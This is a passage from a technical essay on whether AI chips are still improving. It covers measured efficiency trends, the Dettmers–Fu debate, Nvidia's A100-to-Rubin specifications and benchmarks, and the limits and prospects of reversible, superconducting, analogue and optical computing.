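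Designers reduce the problem by stacking logic with memory, which runs much cooler. AMD plans to release a version of its Venice processor in 2027 with 1,152 megabytes of stacked cache. This version will have 96 cores instead of 256 and a top speed of 5.15 gigahertz, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD's Venice-X CPU launches in 2027 with 1152 MB of 3D V-Cache*. Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, will also use stacking. Ibarra and colleagues expect the method to resemble the one AMD already uses in its AI chips.

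Coolant channels between the layers would let every layer run at full power, but they would take up space that the vertical wires need. A vertical wire has to be at least about a tenth as wide as it is long. Manufacturers can thin a layer to about 50 micrometres, so a wire through it can be about 5 micrometres wide. If channels increase the thickness to 300 micrometres, the wire has to be about 30 micrometres wide, and only about one thirty-sixth as many wires fit in the same area. This would reduce the benefit of stacking, much of which comes from having many short connections between layers.

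## What the trends show, and whether AI chips have stopped improving

If heat, wires and leakage are holding AI chips back, measurements of real hardware should show a slowdown. Most long-running series of these measurements show slower growth than in the twentieth century, but none shows that growth has stopped. Some researchers still argue that AI chips have in effect stopped improving, because the recent gains came from changes that designers can make only once.

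### The measured trends

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per kilowatt-hour, all computers | 1946–2009 | 56% | 1.6 |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour, all computers | after 2000 | 31% | 2.6 |
| 16-bit operations per joule, leading AI chips | to 2024 | 40% | 2.1 |
| Performance per watt, AI supercomputers | to 2025 | 34% | 2.4 |
| 16-bit performance per AI chip | to about 2024 | 36% | 2.3 |
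| Performance per dollar, all computers | 25 years to about 2017 | 78% | 1.2 |
| Performance per dollar, successive AI chips | since early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 |
| Performance per dollar, average AI chip bought | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |

The first two rows show Koomey's law, which is based on power measurements of machines at full load. The figures for AI chips come mostly from manufacturers' data sheets, so they describe the chips' maximum possible performance. Several of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database, which covers more than 180 chips. It includes a chip if developers have trained a notable model on it or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning.

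The figure of 40 per cent a year for energy efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and may be a little high for recent years. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40 per cent but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29 per cent a year. According to the same overview, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), an improvement of 32 per cent a year.

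Energy efficiency explains less than a third of the growth in the performance of the largest AI supercomputers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), their performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips, while their power needs doubled every year and their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9.

Computing in general used to get cheaper much faster than AI chips do now. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* estimates that the cost fell tenfold every four years over the long run, and more slowly but steadily from 2011 to 2017. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes AI chips' rising performance to more transistors, better manufacturing and specialised design, with further gains from shorter number formats.

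The last row of the table is Epoch AI's estimate for the average dollar spent. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)

over 24 kinds of chip, so the chips that sell best count most. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more than those of 2024.

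Some of this growth comes from prices and how they are measured, not from better engineering. The H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced the dollar's value. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times the H100's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, and Nvidia's at a price that includes a large profit.

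Differences in number format can also distort comparisons. Epoch AI's overview reports that the H100 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016 and costs six times as much. The H100 would therefore be about 100 times as fast, which is roughly the ratio of its 8-bit rate to the P100's 16-bit rate. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain per dollar would be about half as large.

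### The rising cost of Moore's law

Transistor density grew at about 35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining that growth took far more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. That number rose 18-fold over the period, so each doubling of density took about 18 times as many researchers at the end as at the start.

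Research productivity, the growth rate that each researcher contributes, fell by almost 7 per cent a year. That is about a fifth of the rate at which density rose, so productivity was roughly proportional to density to the power of −0.2. If the number of researchers had stayed constant and this relation had held, density after t years would have been

(1 + 0.07t)⁵

times its initial value. After ten years it would have grown 14-fold instead of 33-fold, and the growth rate would have fallen from 35 to 21 per cent. Growth like this slows from the beginning but never reaches a ceiling. A plateau in research budgets could therefore slow hardware progress well before physics stopped it, and the resulting curve would not be an S-curve.

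People have wrongly announced the end of Moore's law many times. In *Comments on The singularity is nowhere near*, a 2021 discussion of an essay by Dettmers, one commenter cited this record as a reason to doubt Dettmers's forecast. The record justifies some caution, but several of the warnings were right about one measure and wrong about others. Clock speed stopped rising, and gate pitch has hardly shrunk since 2017 and never got as small as engineers forecast that year.

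The same commenter argued more convincingly that physical limits apply to the technology, but that manufacturers can still learn to make the same chip more cheaply after its design has stopped improving.

### Dettmers's case

Dettmers developed widely used methods for running language models with numbers stored in fewer bits. He made an early version of his case in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that structures can't be smaller than atoms, that a given area can shed only so much heat, and that light travels only so far in a second. He added that printing errors become more likely as features shrink, and that larger on-chip memories are slower.

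Dettmers expected chips to reach all of these limits "within a couple of years". He thought another two orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, plus one or two more from neural networks that spread better across many chips. In his view, only quantum computers might go further.

Another contributor to the thread replied that the memory and communication limits were specific to particular technologies, and that stacked memory, multi-chip packages and optical links could relax them. All three are now used in AI hardware or soon will be. A further reply was about the speed of light. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light covers 1,500 km in that time, so a computer about the size of the Moon could pass signals as quickly as a brain does.

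By December 2025 the argument was more specific. Dettmers claimed in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that the performance of graphics processors per unit of cost "maxed out" around 2018. Since then, he argued, designers had relied on features that each work only once:

- 16-bit numbers
- tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single step
- high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor
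- a unit that fetches blocks of data without occupying the processor
- 8-bit numbers, and then 4-bit numbers

He thinks number formats are now close to the best possible, so any further change will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. Better design of whole racks still matters, but he predicted that those gains would run out too, "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". After that, he expects only faster memory and cheaper packaging.

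Half of the features on Dettmers's list came before the supposed peak in 2018. Nvidia's P100 already had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 introduced tensor cores in 2017. Progress before 2018 also depended on features that designers could introduce only once, and they kept finding new ones. Dettmers could still be right that designers have now run out of such features, but the list doesn't establish it.

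### Fu's reply

A week later Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on AI chips) at Together AI, published a reply, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. Large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of a chip's peak rate, and chips that generate text for users often use less than 10 per cent. Fu thinks better software and 4-bit training could use much of the remaining capacity. He also notes that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so their performance is weak evidence of what newer hardware will make possible.

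Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would be a fivefold gain, equal to about four years of growth at 49 per cent a year. No real program reaches 100 per cent, and a more plausible rise to 40 per cent would equal less than two years of growth. Engineers can make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

Dettmers and Fu also disagree about why the capacity is idle. Dettmers writes that a company could easily build a chip with an enormous peak rate, but that memory could not supply it with data. The numbers for Rubin illustrate the difficulty. Its memory can deliver 22 terabytes per second, or 44 trillion 4-bit weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, and the chip can do 35 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. To stay fully busy, it has to use every weight it reads for

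35 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (44 × 10¹² × 2) ≈ 400 tokens

A company can achieve this by serving hundreds of users at once, but each of them then gets a slower answer. Quick responses therefore leave some capacity idle, and software can't recover all of it. Dettmers and Fu repeated this disagreement in *The End of GPU Scaling*, a debate that Turck (2026) hosted, where Dettmers emphasised the movement of data and Fu emphasised the performance that is still unused.

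### From the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's published specifications help separate the sources of improvement since Dettmers's first forecast. The rates below are for floating-point arithmetic and don't count operations the chip can skip.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Main pieces of silicon (dies) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors (billions) | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
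| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |
| 16-bit operations/s (10¹⁵) | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit operations/s (10¹⁵) | – | 2.0 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit operations/s (10¹⁵) | – | – | 10 | 35 |
| 16-bit operations/joule (10¹²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Rubin's 4-bit rate is about 112 times the A100's 16-bit rate. That ratio breaks down into four factors:

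| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| More transistors on each die | 3.1 |
| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 2.1 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 8.75 |

If a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, AI chips have already reached the hundredfold improvement that Dettmers's 2020 forecast allowed. If only 16-bit operations are compared, the improvement from the A100 to Rubin is 13-fold, and his forecast could still come true. Rubin also draws 4.5 times as much power as the A100, so the gain per joule is 25-fold when 4-bit operations are counted equally and less than threefold at 16 bits.

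Dettmers did not say exactly what he meant by capability. If he meant the computation that goes into a model, it has already grown by about as much as he allowed. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and developers achieved much of that by buying more chips and running them longer.

The third factor in the table came entirely from the H100, which had larger matrix circuits and a faster clock than the A100. Since then, 16-bit performance has grown only as fast as the number of transistors. The H100, B200 and Rubin all perform about 12,000 operations per second for each transistor. From the B200 to Rubin, 16-bit operations per joule rose by 7 per cent, or fell by about 17 per cent if Rubin draws 2,300 watts, as one analyst expects.

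For 16-bit arithmetic, then, Dettmers is close to right about the latest generation. But Nvidia used Rubin's extra transistors elsewhere. In the same 8-bit format, Rubin performs 3.5 times as many operations per second as the B200 and 2.3 times as many per joule. Ibarra and colleagues attribute much of this to a change in the tensor cores, which now process twice as long a stretch of a matrix in each instruction.

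Rubin's gains are smaller per dollar than per chip. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the data centre, against $1.84 for the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system. A dollar spent on Rubin buys 1.8 times as much 4-bit or 8-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on that Blackwell chip, and 1.4 times as much memory bandwidth, but about 18 per cent less 16-bit arithmetic.

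The previous step, from the H100 to the GB200, greatly improved performance per dollar, but probably mostly because of pricing. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 chip cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 in late 2025. It had 2.5 times the 16-bit performance and 2.6 times as many transistors, made with a refined version of the same manufacturing process. Nvidia was therefore selling similar transistors for a little over half the price each. This step accounts for much of the 91 per cent jump in 2025, so the average of 49 per cent a year probably overstates how fast the technology itself was improving.

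### Rubin and Blackwell in use

For a company that runs language models, how much text a chip produces per megawatt and per dollar matters more than its peak rate. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues analysed the first such measurements for Rubin. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, had run the language model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack of 72 Rubins. Nobody had independently verified the measurements.

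Ibarra and colleagues compared them with their own tests of the GB200 and the GB300, a later version of Blackwell. The table shows how many times as much text per megawatt Rubin produced. Speed is the number of tokens per second each user receives.

| Speed for each user | Compared with GB300, July 2026 | Compared with GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 2 | under 3 at low speeds |
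| 150 | between 2 and 4 | about 10 |
| 200 | about 4 | about 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 cannot run this fast |

The tenfold figure, which Nvidia featured in its own charts, depends on comparing Rubin with results from year-old software. The 5.4-fold figure also favors Rubin, because it is measured at 300 tokens per second, the GB300's top speed, where the GB300 runs very inefficiently. (The analysis's introduction gives 5.4 as the gain over the GB200, but according to its detailed results the GB200 can't reach that speed.) For ordinary use, a factor of two is the fairest summary.

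Several features of the test put Rubin at a disadvantage. Rubin's software was new, while Blackwell's had improved a great deal in its first year. DeepSeek R1 is small by the standards of 2026, so it made little use of Rubin's larger and faster memory. Each test was also a single 8,000-token request with a 1,000-token answer, whereas AI agents work through long exchanges that need more memory. Nvidia had promised that by the end of September it would submit results that others could check.

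Rubin's performance per dollar was about 1.5 times that of the GB200 with current software at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times at 200 to 250. The GB200 went on sale in late 2024, about two years before Rubin. A 1.5-fold gain in two years is 22 per cent a year, less than half of Epoch AI's trend for price-performance, while a threefold gain is 73 per cent a year. Whether Rubin continued the trend therefore depends on the speed its customers need.

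The comparison also tests Fu's argument, because it includes the same GB200 hardware with older and newer software. At low speeds, Rubin was slightly more than twice as cheap per token as the GB200 with its 2025 software, but only 1.5 times as cheap as the GB200 with its July 2026 software. New software had therefore cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.4 in roughly a year, nearly as much as the move to Rubin did. At 200 tokens per second, new software cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7.

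### Which gains engineers can repeat

Shorter number formats have contributed most to the improvement in AI chips since 2020, but this gain is nearly exhausted. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles a chip's speed and cuts the energy used by the multiplier by more than half. Hennessy's *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* cites 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one on an older process. Formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, so designers could halve them at most twice more, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below 4 bits.

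Rubin's new 3-bit mode shows how small the next step is. The chip stores each weight as a 3-bit index that points to one of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares the same eight values, which brings the total to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the 2.8 trillion weights of the Chinese model Kimi K3 would take up 1,094 gigabytes in this mode, about a quarter less than the roughly 1,490 gigabytes needed in a standard 4-bit format. But the chip multiplies the values as 8-bit numbers, at half its 4-bit speed. Dettmers predicted this kind of trade-off.

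Users have not yet received the full benefit of 4-bit numbers, though. Epoch AI found that earlier formats took three to four years to come into wide use. Blackwell introduced 4-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2024, so on that pattern it would become common in 2027 or 2028.

Specialised circuits have also delivered most of their gain. Fetching and managing one instruction takes 20 to 40 picojoules by Hennessy's figures, many times the energy of the multiplication it triggers. But a tensor core already spreads that energy over hundreds of multiplications.

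Designers can still make chips skip unnecessary work. Rubin has a mode that doubles the speed of a calculation by discarding two of every four intermediate values. Nvidia has offered a similar mode for weights since the A100, but according to Ibarra and colleagues nobody used it, because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. Rubin's mode needs no retraining, but Nvidia had not published its effect on accuracy.

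Designers could also give more of the chip to arithmetic. At a clock speed of about 2 gigahertz, Rubin has roughly 19,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation it completes per cycle, whereas Ho and colleagues' simple multiplier needs about 300. The extra arithmetic would help little without faster memory to supply it with data.

Memory bandwidth has grown 11-fold since the A100, or about 49 per cent a year, as manufacturers have stacked more memory beside the processor and widened the connections to it. They can continue for some time, but high-bandwidth memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI describes it as perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Stacking also does little to reduce latency. Ibarra and colleagues doubt that Rubin's memory has lower latency than Blackwell's, although it has 2.8 times the bandwidth.

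Packaging gains are the easiest to repeat but the least like an improvement in the technology. Joining two dies makes a faster chip but uses twice the silicon and produces about twice the heat. It can still make a group of chips more useful, because data moves faster and with less energy between neighbouring dies than between separate packages. Rack design can also make a group of chips more useful, and Rubin's design needs fewer back-and-forth messages to send data between chips. Nvidia plans to connect several hundred chips with optical links in 2028, which would extend these gains beyond Dettmers's deadline of 2027 if it succeeds.

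Transistors continue to improve, but slowly. The number on each die has tripled since 2020 with little change in the die's area, so density has doubled about every 3.7 years. If density now doubles only every seven years, as imec's roadmap implies, it will add about 10 per cent a year to performance. For price-performance to keep growing at 49 per cent a year, the rest of the growth would have to come from better memory, packaging and software, cheaper manufacture and lower profit margins.

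## Other kinds of computer that might avoid the limits

The argument from physical limits fails if engineers can switch to a technology with a higher ceiling. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the ceiling on silicon assumes that a chip turns all its switching energy into heat. A reversible chip does not, and it can still use ordinary transistors. Superconducting, analogue and optical computers relax other limits, mainly those on wires and on moving data.

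### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum only on the heat from losing information, so a calculation that loses none could in theory release almost no heat. Ordinary programs lose information constantly. A machine could keep a record of everything it would have discarded, but the record would eventually fill its memory, and erasing the record would release the heat the machine had avoided.

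Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed how to get rid of the record without erasing it. The method has three stages:

1. Run the calculation, saving every intermediate result that an ordinary machine would discard.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which turns the saved results back into blanks.

The machine ends up with only the input and the answer. Copying into blank memory loses no information, because the machine can undo the copy by comparing it with the original. Bennett thought this made it plausible that a computer could work at a useful speed while releasing much less than kT of energy per step.

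The machine needs gates that can run backwards, such as the Toffoli gate. It takes three bits and flips the last one only if the other two are both 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c XOR (a AND b))

A Toffoli gate takes three bits, a, b and c. It leaves a and b unchanged and replaces c with c XOR (a AND b), where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. If c starts at 0, the third output is a AND b, and applying the gate again restores the 0. Designers can build any digital circuit from Toffoli gates.

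Suppose a circuit has to check whether four bits are all 1. An ordinary circuit uses three AND gates. In Bennett's method, two Toffoli gates each combine a pair of bits, and a third combines their results. A fourth gate copies the answer, and then the three Toffoli gates run again in reverse order to clear the working memory. Bennett's method therefore takes seven operations instead of three and needs three extra bits of memory.

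In general, running a T-step calculation reversibly takes about 2T steps and extra memory proportional to T, according to Bennett's slides, which the company Zettaflops hosts. A trillion steps would need an impractical amount of memory, so a chip would instead clear its working memory after each small block of work, such as one multiplication.

### Charging a capacitor slowly

Reversible logic saves little energy if the circuit still wastes the energy in its signals. An ordinary chip turns CV² of energy into heat each time it charges and discharges a capacitance C at a supply voltage V.

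Adiabatic circuits avoid most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, over a time t. The current is then steady at I = CV/t, and the heat it produces in a resistance R is

I²Rt = (CV/t)² × Rt = (RC/t)CV²

This holds if t is much longer than RC. Lowering the voltage just as slowly draws the charge back into the supply, with the same small loss. A full cycle therefore loses 2(RC/t)CV² instead of CV². The loss falls to a tenth of CV² if t is 20 times RC, and to a hundredth if t is 200 times RC. Rolandi and colleagues derive a minimum loss that is also proportional to 1/t for a broad class of systems dominated by friction.

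Running an adiabatic circuit ten times slower cuts the heat per operation to a tenth. The circuit also does a tenth as many operations per second, so it uses a hundredth of the power. Ten such circuits therefore match the original throughput with a tenth of the power. An article from FirstPrinciples does the same calculation for chips run at half the clock speed, where two chips do the work of one with half the power.

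The saving becomes expensive if the aim is more throughput from the same power. N circuits running at frequency f have a throughput proportional to Nf and use power proportional to Nf². Combining the two gives

throughput ∝ √(N × power)

In adiabatic computing, ten times the throughput on the same power requires a hundred times as many circuits. The approach raises the limit on energy efficiency, but progress then depends more on how cheaply manufacturers can make circuits and how densely they can pack them.

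Adiabatic circuits also give designers a practical reason to use reversible logic long before the Landauer limit matters. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains that charge can return to the supply only along a path that the logic opens, and selecting that path requires information. If the circuit has discarded that information, it has to dump the charge. Losing a bit then dissipates about CV² of energy, which Thornton puts at roughly a million times the Landauer limit in present CMOS.

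### Leakage sets a new minimum

Slowing down stops helping at some point, because transistors leak for longer during each operation. Thornton writes the energy lost per cycle as

E(t) ≈ (RC/t)CV² + E_residue + P_leak × t

The residue is energy that the circuit fails to recover however fast or slowly it runs, for example because a transistor turns off before all the charge has returned.

The best t makes the leakage loss equal to the charging loss. If a transistor has resistance R when on and R_off when off, the leakage power is about V²/R_off. Ignoring the residue, the smallest possible loss is then

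E_min = 2CV² × √(R/R_off)

If an off transistor leaks a hundred-thousandth of the on-state current, the minimum loss is 0.0063 CV², reached when t is about 316 times RC. An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² each time it charges or discharges the capacitor, so the greatest saving is about 80-fold. The minimum loss is proportional to the square root of the leakage, so cutting leakage a hundredfold increases the possible saving only tenfold. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) describes a similar square-root limit and traces it to Feynman's lectures. Engineers can reduce leakage with thicker insulation, higher threshold voltages or lower temperatures, but a higher threshold makes transistors slower.

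### Michael Frank's case

Michael Frank, who worked on reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and later at Sandia National Laboratories, is one of the main advocates of reversible computing. He accepts that thermal noise sets a minimum signal energy, but points out that no law requires a circuit to turn that energy into heat. In the 2023 Sandia slides, he and Alexander Edwards estimated how far adiabatic switching could reduce this heat with the transistors on the IRDS roadmap.

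In one model, adiabatic circuits complete about 100 times as many switching events per joule as ordinary circuits when each runs at its best voltage. If both run at 0.245 volts, the ratio is about 400. These gains apply at a power density of around 10 milliwatts per square centimetre, a ten-thousandth of what a hot chip releases today. At higher power densities, the circuits switch faster and the advantage shrinks.

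Frank and Edwards called these results preliminary. They left out leakage through the gate's insulation and the extra circuits that reversible designs need. The signal energy in each transistor channel would be only about 27 kT. By the formula for thermal errors, a 27 kT barrier fails about once in 500 billion attempts, so a chip that switches 10²⁰ times a second would make about 200 million errors per second. The 400-fold figure is therefore better treated as an upper bound on this approach's gains than as a forecast.

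### What engineers have built

DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites measurements showing roughly a fivefold saving for one family of circuits, made with an old 130 nm process.

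The most notable recent chip is Ice River, from the London company Vaire Computing, where Frank now works. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank said it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. The supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth like a pendulum.

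Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Vaire compared the power lost in the resonator with the power lost in a conventional driver, which switches the voltage abruptly. The conventional driver lost 1.77 times as much when driving a set of capacitors and 1.41 times as much when driving an adder. The adder's figure is a saving of 29 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in Science News. Simulations had predicted a factor of two.

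The table compares these measurements with simulations from *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026).

| Circuit | Process | Clock speed | Energy saving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaire's capacitors | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.8-fold | Measured |
| Vaire's adder | 22 nm | 500 MHz | 1.4-fold | Measured |
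| Simplest logic gate | 16 nm | 100 MHz | 5.2-fold | Simulated |
| 2-bit multiplier | 16 nm | 100 MHz | 4.9-fold | Simulated |
| 4-bit comparator | 16 nm | 500 MHz | 2.1-fold | Simulated |

A 1.4-fold gain equals about one year of progress at the rate Epoch AI reports for AI chips. As intended, Vaire's test showed that the resonator loses less energy than a conventional driver. It did not show that the adder beats an ordinary adder designed to save energy, and the recovery factors don't account for extra chip area or fetching data from memory. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley said that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that the next chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area.

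### Clock circuits, idle gates and cost

The power supply may be a bigger obstacle than the logic. It has to store the recovered energy between cycles, usually in an inductor (typically a coil of wire), and copper inductors on a chip waste much of that energy. For a 100-watt chip running at 1 gigahertz, DeBenedictis calculates that these inductors would limit the energy saving to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on their shape, even if everything else were perfect. Frank's resonator design wasted only about 0.2 per cent of its stored energy per cycle in simulation, but the simulation used a simplified load.

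Łukowski and colleagues do not count the oscillator's power when calculating their energy savings. Their oscillator draws 1.34 milliwatts and can drive about 1,000 gates without much distortion. At 3 gigahertz, this is about 0.44 femtojoules per gate per cycle. The simplest gate uses about 0.1 femtojoules at its best combination of speed and energy, so the oscillator could easily cancel the saving. They suggest redesigning the oscillator so that the gates store the energy now held in a separate capacitor.

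The simulations also assume that every ordinary gate switches in every cycle. In a typical chip, only about 10 per cent do, and the rest use little energy. An adiabatic gate charges and discharges in every cycle, even if its output stays the same. If it used a fifth as much energy each time as an ordinary gate uses to switch, it would still use twice as much overall as an ordinary gate that switches in a tenth of cycles. Busy arithmetic circuits switch more often, so in *A software-first paradigm for computing architectures*, Vaire proposes reversible logic for repetitive work like matrix multiplication, and conventional logic for control.

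Adiabatic designs need more hardware, even without adding any to make up for their slowness. Thornton notes that most of them carry each bit on two wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing cool, slow chips closely together could make up for their slowness but would raise the cost.

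At present prices, this cost would outweigh the electricity saved. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour in total. If the chip and its share of the rest of the system use 3 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up 24 cents of that, or 7 per cent. Even a chip that used no electricity would be cheaper overall only if it needed less than about 7 per cent more hardware. This slightly understates the savings, because a cooler chip would also need a smaller power supply and less cooling. Reversible chips would be more attractive if a company could not get more power at a reasonable price, or if chips became much cheaper.

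### Superconducting logic

Superconductors lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough, so wires made from them carry steady currents without producing heat. The usual switch in a superconducting circuit is a Josephson junction, a thin barrier between two superconductors, which can switch in a few picoseconds. Superconducting logic could therefore run at tens of gigahertz, well above the clock speeds at which silicon chips have levelled off because of heat.

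Most such circuits have to run at about 4 kelvin, and a refrigerator must pump out whatever heat they release. To move heat Q from a cold temperature T_c to a room at T_h, even a perfect refrigerator needs work of

W = Q × (T_h − T_c)/T_c = Q × (300 − 4)/4 = 74Q

Real refrigerators use several hundred joules of work for each joule they remove.

This penalty cancels most of the energy advantage. A switching junction releases energy roughly equal to its maximum superconducting current multiplied by the magnetic flux quantum, a constant. For a current of 0.1 milliamps, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 1/500 of the 10⁻¹⁶ joules for a present CMOS gate. If the refrigerator uses 400 joules for each joule of heat it removes, the total is 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, almost the same as for the CMOS gate. Superconducting circuits would still save energy on long wires. They can also use the adiabatic principle,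 and Thornton mentions one such design style that already has open-source tools.

Superconducting components are also large. DeBenedictis gives the example of a superconducting process whose wires must be at least 0.8 micrometres wide and 1 micrometre apart, while a leading silicon process has a gate pitch of 0.048 micrometres. A superconducting computer's circuits would therefore cover a much larger area, and signals would take longer to cross it.

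Silicon transistors can be cooled less drastically, to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, where a perfect refrigerator needs only 2.9 joules of energy to remove each joule of heat. Cold transistors also switch off more sharply, so they can run at a lower voltage. In DeBenedictis's example, lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.4 would cut the switching energy by a factor of 6.25. The energy used by a perfect refrigerator would reduce the net saving to a factor of 1.6, and a real refrigerator would probably eliminate the saving.

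The case for energy recovery is stronger in equipment that has to be cold anyway. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors as the power supply for adiabatic silicon circuits, and in one simulation they recycled 29/30 of the energy in each cycle. A chip that controls a quantum computer at 4 kelvin releases 10 to 165 milliwatts of heat, and each milliwatt saved there saves several hundred milliwatts of power at the refrigerator. One layer of inductors could power a chip like this, while Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

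### Analogue and in-memory computing

Much of the energy in an AI chip goes into moving weights from memory to the arithmetic circuits. In-memory computing avoids this by doing the arithmetic inside the memory. In the analogue version, each cell in a grid stores a weight as an electrical conductance G, and the chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages. A cell passes a current of G × V, and the currents in each column add up:

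I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + G₃V₃ + …

One measurement of the column's current thus gives the result of many multiplications and additions.

Noise makes precise analogue results expensive. Heat causes the voltage on a capacitor to fluctuate by about √(kT/C). To distinguish 2ᵇ levels, as a b-bit number requires, these fluctuations must be smaller than V/2ᵇ, so

CV² > 4ᵇ × kT

Each additional bit of precision in an analogue result takes four times the energy. The minimum is about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a 4-bit result, 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 8 bits and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for 16 bits. Ho and colleagues' ceiling on the efficiency of digital CMOS implies about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a 16-bit one. Analogue arithmetic could therefore use less energy than the best possible digital CMOS at 4 bits, but at 16 bits it would use more, even if a thousand multiplications shared each measurement.

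Katti and colleagues report that HERMES, an analogue research chip from IBM, performs 9.76 trillion operations per joule at low precision but only 2.48 trillion in its more precise mode. They list Nvidia's H100 at 5.65 trillion for comparison, but that figure counts operations the H100 can skip. Without them, the H100 performs about 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's Rubin, at about 9.7 trillion, already roughly matches HERMES's low-precision mode. IBM made HERMES with an older 14 nm process, so a version made with a newer process could do better.

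The most efficient of these chips, Intel's Loihi 2, is digital. It performs 15 trillion operations per joule and keeps ordinary memory next to its processing circuits. If its operations are comparable with those of the other chips, much of the gain in efficiency may come from shortening the distance to memory rather than from analogue arithmetic.

Analogue memory cells also vary from one to the next, and HERMES can store only a limited number of weights. A grid has to hold a model's weights permanently to avoid moving them, so a model with trillions of weights would need trillions of cells. In-memory computing therefore replaces a limit on memory bandwidth with a limit on how many precise cells a manufacturer can afford to make. Katti and colleagues expect brain-inspired chips like these to suit sensors and robots first, and think data centres are unlikely to use them alongside Nvidia's graphics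 processors soon.

### Optical computing

Light can carry many signals through the same channel at different wavelengths, without charging a wire. It can also do some arithmetic. A device that dims a beam to 30 per cent of its brightness multiplies the input by 0.3, and a detector that collects several beams adds them. An optical chip can multiply a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix in little more than the time light takes to cross the chip.

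The inputs and results still have to pass through electronics. Each list requires n conversions into light and n back, for n² multiplications. If the chip uses a matrix for m lists before loading another, and each conversion takes energy E_c, then

energy per multiplication = 2E_c/n + E_c/m

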